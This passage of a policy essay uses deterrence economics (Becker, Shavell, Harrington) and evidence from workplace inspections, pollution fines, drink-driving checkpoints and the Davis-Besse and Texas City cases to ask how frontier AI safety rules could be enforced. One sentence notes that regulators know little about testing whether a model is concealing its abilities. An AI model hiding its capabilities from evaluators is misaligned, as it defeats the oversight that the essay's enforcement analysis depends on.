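In the August 2024 letter, Anthropic expected that prescriptive rules might make more sense in as little as two to three years, once developers had established best practices. The two-year mark was August 2026. Anthropic also warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible in one to three years, so by its own estimates, serious misuse could become possible before prescriptive rules made more sense.

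Some safety practices were already common in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The frameworks then in use called for testing each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities and strengthening safeguards if it crossed a threshold. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 1047 as writing into law what the largest AI companies had already promised. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

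There is much less agreement on what the plan should contain. *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813, which would set up independent panels of AI experts, academics and officials to devise safety standards. The state Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. Lawmakers would have little need for such panels if developers and officials already agreed on the standards. The bill's title, the Voluntary AI Standards Act, also suggests that its supporters did not think the field was ready for compulsory ones.

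Waiting for the field to mature may not solve the problem. Anthropic cited aerospace and cars as mature industries in which prescriptive rules often work. Engineers in those industries learned from a long series of crashes, but AI developers may not get a comparable series of survivable accidents.

Some parts of the field can also mature before others. Computer security is much older than frontier AI, and its experts have thousands of thefts to learn from, so officials could prescribe some protections for a model's files with reasonable confidence. They know far less about how to test whether a model is concealing its abilities, so a duty to plan and report is probably the most they could enforce there without guessing.

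A rule based on a guess may still be worth enforcing if it places little burden on developers. For example, a requirement that a developer be able to shut its model down quickly needs only a modest chance of working to justify the burden, though it might prove useless in the worst catastrophe. It also does little to stop the developer from trying something better.

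## Detection, size of penalty and willingness to enforce

Even a well-chosen rule changes what a company does only if the company expects to lose by breaking it. In the earlier example, a company could save $50 million by skipping a safety measure, and any fine above $50 million was enough to deter it because the fine was certain. In practice, fines are not certain, because officials miss some breaches and forgive others.

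The simple model of deterrence used so far comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay the Chicago economist first published in 1968. In symbols, a fine deters a company from a breach when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company ends up paying, F is the fine and G is what the company gains from the breach. If the gain is $50 million and the chance of paying is 25 per cent, the fine has to be more than $200 million. A fine that merely took back the $50 million would cost the company $12.5 million on average and leave it $37.5 million ahead. Even if every offender paid, Shavell warns, a fine equal to the gain would fail whenever a court slightly underestimated the gain.

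The chance that a company pays a penalty for a breach depends on whether inspectors find it and whether officials then punish it. If inspectors find half of all breaches and officials punish half of those, the chance is 25 per cent. It would double if either inspectors found every breach or officials punished every breach found.

### When the fine can't go any higher

Raising a fine costs the state very little compared with paying inspectors. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the expected fine, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of being caught, the state should catch very few of them and impose very large fines on those it catches. Shavell extends this to the extreme case, where the cheapest policy is to confiscate everything owned by the few offenders who are caught.

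The policy fails when the offender owns too little to pay a large enough fine. In Shavell's example, a person with $5,000 can gain $100 from an offence and has a 1 per cent chance of being fined. The largest possible expected penalty is $50, so no fine will deter them. The company with $5 billion is in the same position if its chance of being fined for the breach, which is worth $50 million to it, is below 1 per cent. A company can also limit the fine it could pay by moving the work into a subsidiary. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a review of research on enforcement, describes large American corporations moving their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets. If a subsidiary had only $100 million, a fine on it could deter the same breach only if the chance of being fined was above 50 per cent.

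Legislatures set ceilings too, as they have in the frontier AI laws. A ceiling fixes the lowest chance of paying that can still deter:

| Largest fine the law allows | Chance of paying needed to deter a $50 million breach |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | More than 5% |
| $200 million | More than 25% |
| $100 million | More than 50% |
| $50 million or less | No chance is high enough |

Some caps on fines apply to each day of a breach. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give the example of a $5,000 daily limit for breaking an environmental rule. The most a firm could be fined for a year-long breach would be about $1.8 million, which is a lot for a hotel but small compared with the gain for a firm that saves $50 million by not complying.

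Once a fine has reached its ceiling, officials can increase deterrence only by making payment more likely. Suppose the ceiling is $200 million and the company in the earlier example has a 20 per cent chance of paying. Its expected fine is $40 million, which is less than the safety measure costs, so it skips the measure. If better inspection raises the chance to 30 per cent, the expected fine rises to $60 million and the company buys the measure. The measure removes $400 million of expected harm, so the inspections would be worth having even if they cost tens of millions of dollars.

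Becker points out that doubling the chance of punishment and doubling the fine have the same effect on someone who cares only about the average penalty. Doubling the fine has more effect on cautious people. People with experience of the courts often claim that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. That would be true of offenders who enjoy taking risks, and Shavell adds that it could be true where offenders can't pay large fines. Very large fines for small offences also strike people as unfair. Deterring litterers might take a $200 fine if the police rarely catch them, but many people would think $20 was plenty.

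For catastrophic risks, finding more breaches also lets officials order companies to install missing safety measures before anything goes wrong, whereas a larger fine does not fix a breach that nobody has found. Becker's condition leaves out this advantage.

### Finding a breach when nothing has gone wrong

Officials who want to penalise a hotel for having no sprinklers before there is a fire have to look for the breach, and they may not know how many such breaches they are missing. Heyes notes that regulators usually list a factory as compliant unless they have shown that it isn't. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government, estimated that only 3 per cent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits were.

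Inspectors are best at finding violations that persist, such as a missing alarm or a locked fire exit. A single visit can also cover many rules, which spreads the cost. But inspectors see a site only on the day they come, and a company can make violations harder to find. If a factory has 20 waste outlets, one of them illegal, and an inspector has time to test five, the chance of finding the illegal one is 25 per cent. If the factory builds 20 more outlets that are all legal, the chance falls to 12.5 per cent, and the fine needed to deter a breach that gains the company $50 million doubles to $400 million.

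Heyes calls this investing in "uninspectability" and gives the example of American inspectors, who must start inspecting a factory from outside its fence with remote sensors, so a company can hide its pollution better just by buying more land. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections encourage companies to spend more on concealment, while more thorough ones encourage them to choose equipment that is easier to inspect. Regulators should therefore lean towards fewer and more thorough inspections than simpler models imply.

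A skipped test leaves nothing for an inspector to look at, but an auditor can reconstruct what happened over a whole year by comparing test records with staff timetables, computer logs and the dates of decisions. The auditor still depends on what the company wrote down, and may lose next year's contract over a harsh report if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

A company usually knows more than anyone else about its own conduct, so many laws oblige it to report. One survey that Heyes cites found that American state agencies required reports from 28 per cent of air polluters and 84 per cent of water polluters. Regulators can learn from mandatory reports about events that no outsider would have thought to ask about. But a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and it may lie about one it committed on purpose. Failing to report is then an offence in itself, and it may be easier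 to prove that a company hid an email about a failed test than that the test was inadequate.

Employees can reveal that a company has lied about safety. An engineer may know that a manager cancelled a test because the result would have delayed a launch, a fact that records rarely show. But officials can't count on a whistleblower coming forward. Someone has to know about the breach, recognise it as one, and care enough to risk their career by reporting it. The fewer people a company tells, the less likely this is. Some whistleblowers are also mistaken or have a grudge, so officials need the time and expertise to check their allegations.

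Combining inspections, audits, reports and whistleblowers can make up for the weakness of each. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of revealing a breach, together they would reveal it about 34 per cent of the time. In practice they aren't fully independent, because a company that falsifies its test records can deceive the auditor and the regulator with the same document. Evidence that doesn't pass through management is therefore especially valuable.

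### Why companies obey when fines are rare

Under Becker's condition, many companies that obey environmental rules should be breaking them. The economist Winston Harrington pointed this out in 1988. In Connecticut, one of the states he examined, officials issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year. According to Heyes, they imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and the average penalty was $221. That is less than $6 per known violation, far below the cost of pollution-control equipment, yet American companies seemed to comply most of the time.

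Harrington's answer was that companies care about how the regulator will treat them later. Suppose the regulator divides companies into a lenient group and a strict group. It rarely inspects the lenient group and punishes violations there lightly or not at all, but a company it catches moves to the strict group, where inspections are frequent and fines are high. A company can leave the strict group only if an inspector finds it obeying the rules. Companies in the strict group therefore obey partly to avoid the fine and partly to return to the lenient group.

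Cason and Gangadharan tested this with 114 students at Purdue University, who played companies in a computer game. After each round there was a 90 per cent chance of another. In one version, obeying the rule cost 200 per round. Inspectors checked players in the lenient group 20 per cent of the time and fined violators 50. They checked players in the strict group 50 per cent of the time and fined violators 300, so violating there cost an average of 150 per round, still less than obeying.

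A player in the strict group who never obeyed could expect to lose 1,500 over the rest of the game. But an inspector who found a player obeying would send that player back to the lenient group nine times in ten. Players who obeyed until they escaped, then broke the rule again until caught, could expect to lose only about 880. Harrington's effect depends on this chance of escape. When the experimenters cut it to one in ten, players could no longer expect to lose less by obeying.

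The students behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but the gap between the strict and lenient groups was smaller. In the version with an easy escape, the theory predicts that students would always obey in the strict group and never in the lenient one. They obeyed 63 per cent of the time in the strict group and 11 per cent in the lenient one.

Other economists doubt that Harrington's answer is the whole explanation. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, finds that it may not hold unless companies are identical and the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest that regulators trade tolerance in one area for obedience in another. Suppose a company must obey two rules that cost $15 million each, and the largest fine for breaking either is $10 million. If officials punish every breach, the company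 breaks both rules and pays $20 million in fines. If they offer to overlook one breach in return for obedience to the other rule, the company spends $15 million and obeys one rule instead of neither. The offer reduces compliance if the company would otherwise have obeyed both rules.

Some companies may also comply because they are honest or afraid of their customers. Regulators knew little about who was really complying, so compliance may have been lower than it seemed, which would explain part of the puzzle.

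Later work estimates the value of punishing repeat offenders more severely. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels some polluters "high priority violators" and subjects them to closer scrutiny and larger fines. The working paper by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that received this label in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other pollutants. The next year, the refinery paid double the usual fine for a small release similar to some of its earlier ones. It then made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment, and lost the label in 2013.

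The published version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what would happen if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. If the agency collected the same amount in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent. To keep the damage the same, it would have to collect more than six times as much in fines. These figures come from a model of how plants respond to regulators, fitted to several years of American data. Nobody has tried the change on real factories.

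Escalation works well for air pollution because a first offence usually does limited damage, and the threat of stricter treatment can prevent many later ones. It is a poor defence against a breach that could cause a catastrophe the first time. In the students' game, a player following the best plan would have obeyed in only about three rounds out of ten over the long run.

A regulator could adapt the idea by increasing scrutiny after lesser breaches, such as late reports or missing records, so that it is watching a company closely before the company does anything more dangerous. Harrington's scheme is also meant to save on inspections when there are thousands of factories. If only five companies could cause the catastrophe, a regulator can treat all five as if they were in the strict group.

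### Making it safe to confess

Fines give companies a reason to obey safety rules, but also a reason to hide violations. Hiding them does the most harm when the hidden event is a near miss from which others could have learned how to prevent a disaster. Marc Baumgartner, president of an international association of air traffic controllers, told FlightGlobal that cars had become safer partly because serious crashes provide so much data. Airliners crash too seldom for that, so aviation has to learn from incidents in which nobody died. An official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, guessed that controllers left more than ten incidents unreported for every one they reported.

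Even mild consequences can stop people reporting incidents. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake when they saw a jumbo jet being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. According to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon, Dutch controllers then reported half as many incidents.

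In Denmark, publicity alone also reduced reporting. A freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports in 1997, and the next year it received half as many as in 1996, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory but kept the reports confidential and barred prosecutors from using them against the people who filed them. Reporting had clearly improved after two years, according to a paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Dekker and Laursen write that confidential systems generally receive many more reports, but lose most of them when courts threaten to expose the contributors. More reports give investigators more information, but they don't prove that flying became safer.

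The United States has combined penalties with protection for honest reporters since 1975. Pilots, mechanics and others can report a safety problem to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before passing on what it has learned. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, may not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It can still learn of a violation in some other way. If it does, it may formally find that the person broke the rules, but according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

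- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board agreed that an airman's conduct was not deliberate but upheld a ruling that it was not inadvertent either, so the waiver didn't apply. Someone deciding whether to report their own violation therefore can't be sure it will count as inadvertent.

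A complete waiver would be a mistake for deliberate breaches, because the company could save $50 million by breaking the rule, report itself and keep the money. Louis Kaplow and Shavell proposed a smaller concession. In Shavell's illustration, offenders have a 50 per cent chance of paying a $100 fine, so their expected fine is $50. If the state reduces the fine to $49.99 for anyone who confesses, confessing is slightly cheaper than staying silent, and breaking the rule is hardly more attractive than before. The state spends less on investigations, and it learns about dangers such as a toxic leak while there is still time to contain them.

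The same method would work for the $50 million breach. Suppose the fine is $240 million and the chance of paying it is 25 per cent, so a company that stays silent expects to lose $60 million. If the state reduces the fine to $55 million for companies that confess, confessing costs the company less than silence but more than it gained from the breach. The reduced fine has to lie between that gain and the expected penalty for silence. If detection is so weak that the expected penalty is below $50 million, no reduced fine can both encourage confession and deter the breach, so leniency for confessions can't replace inspections.

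An accidental breach brings the violator no gain that a penalty needs to remove, so the state can safely set a very low penalty for accidental breaches that are reported. This is a good reason for the FAA to limit its waiver to inadvertent violations. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a company's pollution equipment sometimes comes unplugged, and a company that reports the fault must fix it. If the fine for the fault is too high, companies keep quiet and leave the equipment unplugged. A lower fine can therefore produce cleaner air, provided that the penalty for concealment stays high.

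These sums leave out the other consequences of confessing, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and closer attention from regulators. A company may therefore need a much larger discount than Shavell's one cent. Anonymity is also harder to offer to a company than to a pilot. Removing the name from a report hides one pilot among thousands, but in an industry of five companies everyone might guess who sent it.

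### Whether officials will punish a company that has hurt nobody

The deterrence condition assumes that officials who find a serious breach will impose the fine. Before an accident, they have several reasons not to. The company can point to its clean record and to the jobs that a heavy fine might endanger, while the people the fine protects don't know they were at risk. If the company has already corrected the breach, fining it brings no immediate gain in safety. The benefit comes from deterring other companies, and officials can easily decide to forgo it in a single case. But a company that expects officials to make such exceptions has less to fear from breaking the rule.

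Large fines can make officials even more reluctant to punish. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh. Suppose inspectors find half of all breaches, and officials punish half of those with a fine of $240 million. The expected penalty for a breach is $60 million. If the legislature doubles the fine and officials respond by punishing only a quarter of the breaches found, the expected penalty is still $60 million.

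Companies can also win over the regulator, which economists call "capture". *Optimal Enforcement of Safety Law* (Van den Bergh and Visscher, 2008) lists this as a disadvantage of regulation compared with lawsuits by victims, since pressure groups may influence the rules in their own favour. The danger is probably greatest in a new and technical industry, where officials rely on a few companies for information and may hope to work for one of them later.

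Even a determined agency may not have enough people to defend its decisions in court. William Reilly, when he ran the EPA, said that four out of five of his decisions were contested there. A company facing a $240 million fine can reasonably spend $20 million on lawyers, which may be more than the agency can spend on the case. In one model that Heyes reviews, raising the fine for illegal dumping can increase dumping, because companies put so much more effort into fighting the penalty.

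Van den Bergh and Visscher argue that a state should add enforcement only until the extra cost equals the extra benefit, so it should let some breaches go. This is sensible for litter, but it is a much weaker excuse for tolerating a breach that carries hundreds of millions of dollars of expected harm. A finance ministry looking for savings may still undervalue inspectors because it can't see any disasters they have recently prevented.

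A legislature can leave officials less room to back down by fixing the penalty in advance, as it does with parking tickets. If a company files its safety plan 30 days late, it owes a set amount for each day, and no official has to decide whether it deserves leniency. Companies also know what to expect. Fixed penalties work well for breaches that are easy to define, but badly for questions of judgement, such as whether a test was thorough enough. An obligation to sue, like the one in the first version of SB 1047, goes further. It protects officials from pressure to be lenient, but also prevents them from overlooking an honest mistake.

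Another option is to give enforcement to someone else. An agency with its own income and a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss should find it easier to fine a popular company, though it would still need engineers. Several American environmental laws also let private citizens sue polluters, and Heyes reports that such suits had become a major part of enforcement under the Clean Water Act. They are less promising where the evidence is secret, because a campaign group can read a factory's published discharge figures but not a company's confidential safety tests. Private suits can also undermine Harrington's scheme, which works only if the regulator can promise to go easy on companies in the lenient group.

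If a regulator published every breach it found, with the penalty or the reason for not imposing one, officials would find it harder to let breaches go unpunished without anyone noticing. Shavell notes that enforcement agencies generally don't publish the odds of punishment, so offenders have to guess. A public list would let companies see that the threat was real. Publicity can also be a penalty. In their working paper, Blundell and colleagues estimate that being a high priority violator costs an average plant the equivalent of a $10,900 fine every three months, on top of its actual fines, and suggest that damage to its reputation may be part of the reason.

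Denmark's experience shows the risk of publishing everything. A regulator could name the companies it has penalised for deliberate or concealed breaches. It could also publish what it learns from honest reports of mistakes without saying who sent them, as NASA does with reports from pilots.

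## What inspections and fines have achieved in other dangerous activities

Governments have inspected factories, tested drivers and fined polluters for decades, and economists have measured some of the results. The best evidence concerns accidents common enough to count. In industries where disasters are rare, the evidence comes from individual cases, including a reactor in Ohio whose lid had almost corroded through and a refinery in Texas that exploded.

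### Inspecting workplaces by lottery

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors rarely choose workplaces at random. They often come after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit have more injuries than others, and a simple comparison makes inspections look harmful. Following one workplace over time makes inspections look more effective than they are, because injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes.

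California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided both problems by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The estimate for injuries is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 18 per cent. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or drove companies out of business.

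In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) said the benefit seemed to last at least five years. He also listed three studies from 1979 to 1991 that found no link between inspections and injuries, though none used random selection. In the California study, the researchers didn't know which other workplaces had been in the random draw, so they had to assemble the comparison group themselves. For that reason, the U.S. Department of Labor's review rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate".

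A larger test came from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which used a lottery to decide which high-injury workplaces to inspect. The same three economists studied 13,251 of these workplaces and announced in advance how they would judge the result. Workplaces selected by the lottery had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over about four years than those not selected. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 per cent of the time. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the study, therefore calls the finding "highly suggestive" but not yet strong evidence.

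*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that inspections under the same programme reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent, or 2.4 injuries per inspection over five years. The 3 per cent figure is probably lower in part because it does not adjust for later inspections in the comparison group. In the three years after the lottery, inspectors visited 24 per cent of the workplaces that had lost it, which made the two groups more alike.

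Even the lower estimate makes inspections look worthwhile. It implies that each completed inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries. Preventing them was worth about $40,000, at the roughly $50,000 per injury that the researchers use elsewhere, while an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. The comparison leaves out what employers spent fixing the hazards.

The effect is uneven, though. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate at which OSHA inspections became more likely. They estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injury cases per 100 full-time workers, mostly in manufacturing. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) report that between 1992 and 1998, inspections with penalties had a preventive effect at smaller manufacturing plants but not at those with more than 250 workers. This is discouraging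 for preventing catastrophes, since refineries and reactors are large workplaces. But large plants may already have had more safety staff, and so less to gain from an inspection.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the threat of a fine, because an inspector who can impose one may also point out a hazard that the manager had missed. The studies also compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, so they miss any improvement at companies that feared a visit but never had one, and deterrence depends mainly on those companies.

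### What happens at companies that nobody fined

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, looked for this wider effect among 217 large American pulp and paper mills. Each mill had a permit limiting its water pollution, and the regulator could fine it for exceeding the limit. Mills had to report their discharges every month, so the researchers could see violations even without an inspection.

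After a regulator fined one mill, the probability of a violation across the state fell by about 64 per cent in the following year and about 27 per cent in the year after that. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Earlier research looked only at the fined plant and so missed most of the benefit.

Formal warnings and orders that cost a mill no money had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did. The size of the fine also mattered little. Raising a fine by 1 per cent reduced violations by about 0.11 per cent, which implies that doubling it would reduce them by only about 7 per cent.

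A likely reason is that fines were rare. Only eight of the 23 regulators in the sample imposed any for these pollutants, and most violations that regulators knew about went unpunished. A manager who hears that a neighbour has paid a fine learns that the regulator is willing to impose them, so the manager's estimate of p in the deterrence condition rises from almost nothing to a level that matters.

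The percentages are also large partly because violations were uncommon. Just over 2 per cent of mills exceeded their limits in an average month, so a 64 per cent fall would leave a little under 1 per cent doing so.

After seeing a neighbour punished, mills might have lied more about their pollution rather than reducing it. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported worse results when an inspector was present, as they would if they usually lied, and found no significant difference. The test would miss a mill that usually lied but cleaned up for the inspector's visit. But employees who lied risked prison, whereas the company paid the fine for pollution.

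Publicity can spread the effect of a fine to other workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about workplaces it had fined at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It didn't announce the threshold. Where the threshold was $40,000, a workplace fined $41,000 was much like one fined $39,000, but far more likely to appear in the newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this to compare similar workplaces near those fined just above the threshold with similar workplaces near those fined just below it.

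A press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. The effect weakened with distance but was still visible 50 kilometres away. Serious accidents fell as well. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's 2017 draft gave a minimum of 40, so the number depends a good deal on the method, but either would be a remarkably large effect for one press release.

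Managers seem to have feared their own workers more than the regulator. Nearby workplaces improved a great deal where unions were strong, even if they had no union themselves, but Johnson found no improvement where unions were weak, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). If managers had simply concluded that OSHA was getting tougher, they should have responded in both places. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about the press release than the fine, according to Johnson, quoted by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

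Publicity is therefore an uncertain tool for other industries. It worked where someone local could use the news to put pressure on the company. It can also end quickly for political reasons, as when the Trump administration dropped the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

Without publicity, inspections do not appear to make other companies safer. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, used the federal inspection lottery to test whether inspecting one workplace made its neighbours safer, and detected no effect on other companies. At other sites belonging to the same company, one inspection lowered the rate of serious injuries by 2.2 per cent over four years, or by 7.7 per cent at sites in the same region. The simplest explanation is that news of an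 inspection reaches the company's head office but not its competitors.

### Sending inspectors to the right place

More inspections don't help much if they go to the wrong factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with an environmental regulator in India, which doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories. The extra visits were also random, and compliance rose only slightly.

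The regulator had already been focusing on the factories it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten visits a year, while half of all factories received less than one. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

Evidence from the American inspection lottery supports the same conclusion. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. OSHA had relied heavily on past injury rates, but the workplaces with the worst records are not necessarily the most dangerous today, as The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) points out.

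All these methods learn from earlier injuries or pollution. They would be little use for choosing between two refineries that have never exploded.

### Testing drivers before they crash

Drink-driving fines are among the clearest penalties for breaking a safety rule whether or not anyone is harmed. In countries that allow random breath testing, police can test drivers without any reason to suspect them.

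The Community Guide's *Reducing Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2000), an American research review, covers 11 studies of random alcohol testing. Crashes thought to involve alcohol fell by a median of 18 per cent, and fatal crashes fell by a median of 22 per cent in the six studies that measured them. However, studies of successful programmes are more likely to be published. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* estimates that checkpoints reduce crashes by 17 per cent, or 14 per cent after correcting for this bias.

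Police usually decide when and where to set up checkpoints, which creates the same difficulty as with factory inspections. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of checkpoints, in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations held checkpoints on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers, others moved between their three best roads on random days, and the rest carried on as before.

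Police checkpoints for drunk driving that moved between locations reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, because drivers learned where the police were. The number of drunk drivers caught each night fell over time at the fixed checkpoints but held steady at the moving ones.

The penalties were small, usually about $50 for a drunk driver, and police caught fewer than two drunk drivers at an average checkpoint, so most of the benefit must have come from drivers they never caught. Rajasthan also had very few checkpoints to begin with. Surveyors who spent 925 nights watching police stations in the comparison group saw a checkpoint on only seven. A country that already tests many drivers would probably gain less from testing more.

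The contrast between fixed and moving checkpoints may help explain why extra inspections did so little at the American paper mills. Inspectors there had to discuss their plans with managers before they began, and the law barred purely random visits. A company that knows when an inspector is coming and what the inspector will look at can prepare, much as a driver who knows where a checkpoint is can avoid it.

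In December 2014 Scotland cut its drink-driving limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, but did not do much more to enforce it. England and Wales kept the old limit. Road accidents in Scotland did not fall, either over time or relative to England and Wales, according to a summary by NIHR, the British research funder that paid for the study. The researchers thought the most likely reasons were too little random testing and publicity. The study used data on all accidents, so it could have missed a small fall in those involving alcohol.

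Publicity seems to matter for drivers as it did for employers. The Global Road Safety Partnership's *Drink Drive FactSheet* (2025) lists visible enforcement and public awareness as key reasons testing works. The effect can fade quickly. In Binghamton, New York, police ran checkpoints in waves over two years, and the improvement seemed to disappear soon after each wave ended.

Companies are harder to test than drivers because inspectors have no equivalent of a breathalyser for a chemical plant. A breathalyser measures the danger directly, in seconds and for almost no money, and experience with millions of crashes shows how dangerous a given reading is.

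### The hole in the reactor lid

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident without releasing any radioactive material. Its fuel sat in a steel vessel full of hot, pressurised water containing boric acid. The acid leaked through the vessel's lid and slowly ate into the steel from outside. In March 2002 workers found that it had gone nearly all the way through the six-inch lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the water.

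The operator, a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy, had missed an earlier chance to find the damage when it restarted the reactor in May 2000 without properly tracing and stopping the leak. In late 2001 its employees made false statements to the American nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to persuade it that the plant could safely run past the end of the year.

An NRC official, Virgilio, thought Davis-Besse's other safety systems would have prevented a disaster if they had worked. But he called the hole "the first step in a series of things that could happen", according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*.

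No member of the public had been hurt, so any penalty had to be for breaking the rules. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million. The NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) describes it as the agency's largest ever. According to The Engineer, $5 million was for restarting the reactor in 2000 and the rest was for other violations, including giving the NRC inaccurate information.

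The company then agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution over the false statements, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). It couldn't pass either sum on to its customers. Prosecutors also pursued individuals, and in 2008 a judge sentenced one former employee, David Geisen, to four months of home confinement.

These penalties came before any harm to the public, but five years after the restart they punished. Only the penalty the company expected in May 2000 could have deterred that restart, and it had little reason to expect a large one. ISHN, a safety magazine, reports that the 2005 fine more than doubled the NRC's previous record, which must therefore have been below $2.8 million. The repairs kept the reactor shut for two years and cost $600 million, or about $820,000 a day. A fine equal to the earlier record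 would have cost the company less than four days of such a shutdown.

The $600 million also raises a problem for the theory of deterrence, because the company had a far stronger financial reason to look after its reactor than any fine could have given it, yet it still let the lid corrode. Either its managers didn't understand the danger, or they cared more about keeping the plant running that year. A larger fine might have deterred managers who knew about the risk and accepted it, but it would have had less effect on managers who never noticed the risk.

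The company changed its conduct mostly before it paid either penalty. The NRC allowed the reactor to restart in 2004, only after the company had replaced the lid and put safety first in how it ran the plant. NRC inspectors made extra visits until 2009 and reviewed 20 assessments by outside organisations. The shutdown was a preventive measure, but it was probably also a stronger incentive than the fines, since the company lost money every day the plant stood idle. The fines may have made other operators more careful, as fines did among the paper mills, but nobody seems to have measured this.

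Hauter (2005), in *NRC's Proposed Fine Against Nuclear Operator FirstEnergy Does Not Absolve Agency*, a statement for the campaign group Public Citizen, called the fine "too little too late" and blamed the NRC for not enforcing its own rules. The criticism is fair about timing, because inspectors who had insisted on seeing a clean reactor lid in 2000 would have done more good than a record fine in 2005.

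### Texas City before and after the explosion

At the Texas City refinery, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, identified a hazard 13 years before it killed anyone. The refinery used tall drums to catch liquid and gas released from its equipment in an emergency. The drums vented the gas straight into the air instead of sending it to a flare, which would have burned it off safely. In 1992 OSHA cited the refinery, then owned by Amoco, over one of these drums. It later withdrew the citation as part of a settlement, and the refinery kept using the design.

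BP took over a refinery when it merged with Amoco. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid flowed into a drum and erupted from the top, and the vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it less severe.

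In September 2005, OSHA fined BP about $21 million for more than 300 violations. The fine was a record for the agency but only about a thousandth of BP's profit that year. BP also agreed to correct the hazards.

In October 2009, OSHA announced that BP had failed to correct hazards covered by an earlier agreement. It proposed new fines of $87.4 million, made up of $56.7 million for 270 such failures and $30.7 million for 439 violations that inspectors had since found and judged to be wilful. BP disputed the fines but eventually paid about $50.6 million for the uncorrected hazards and $13 million for most of the other violations.

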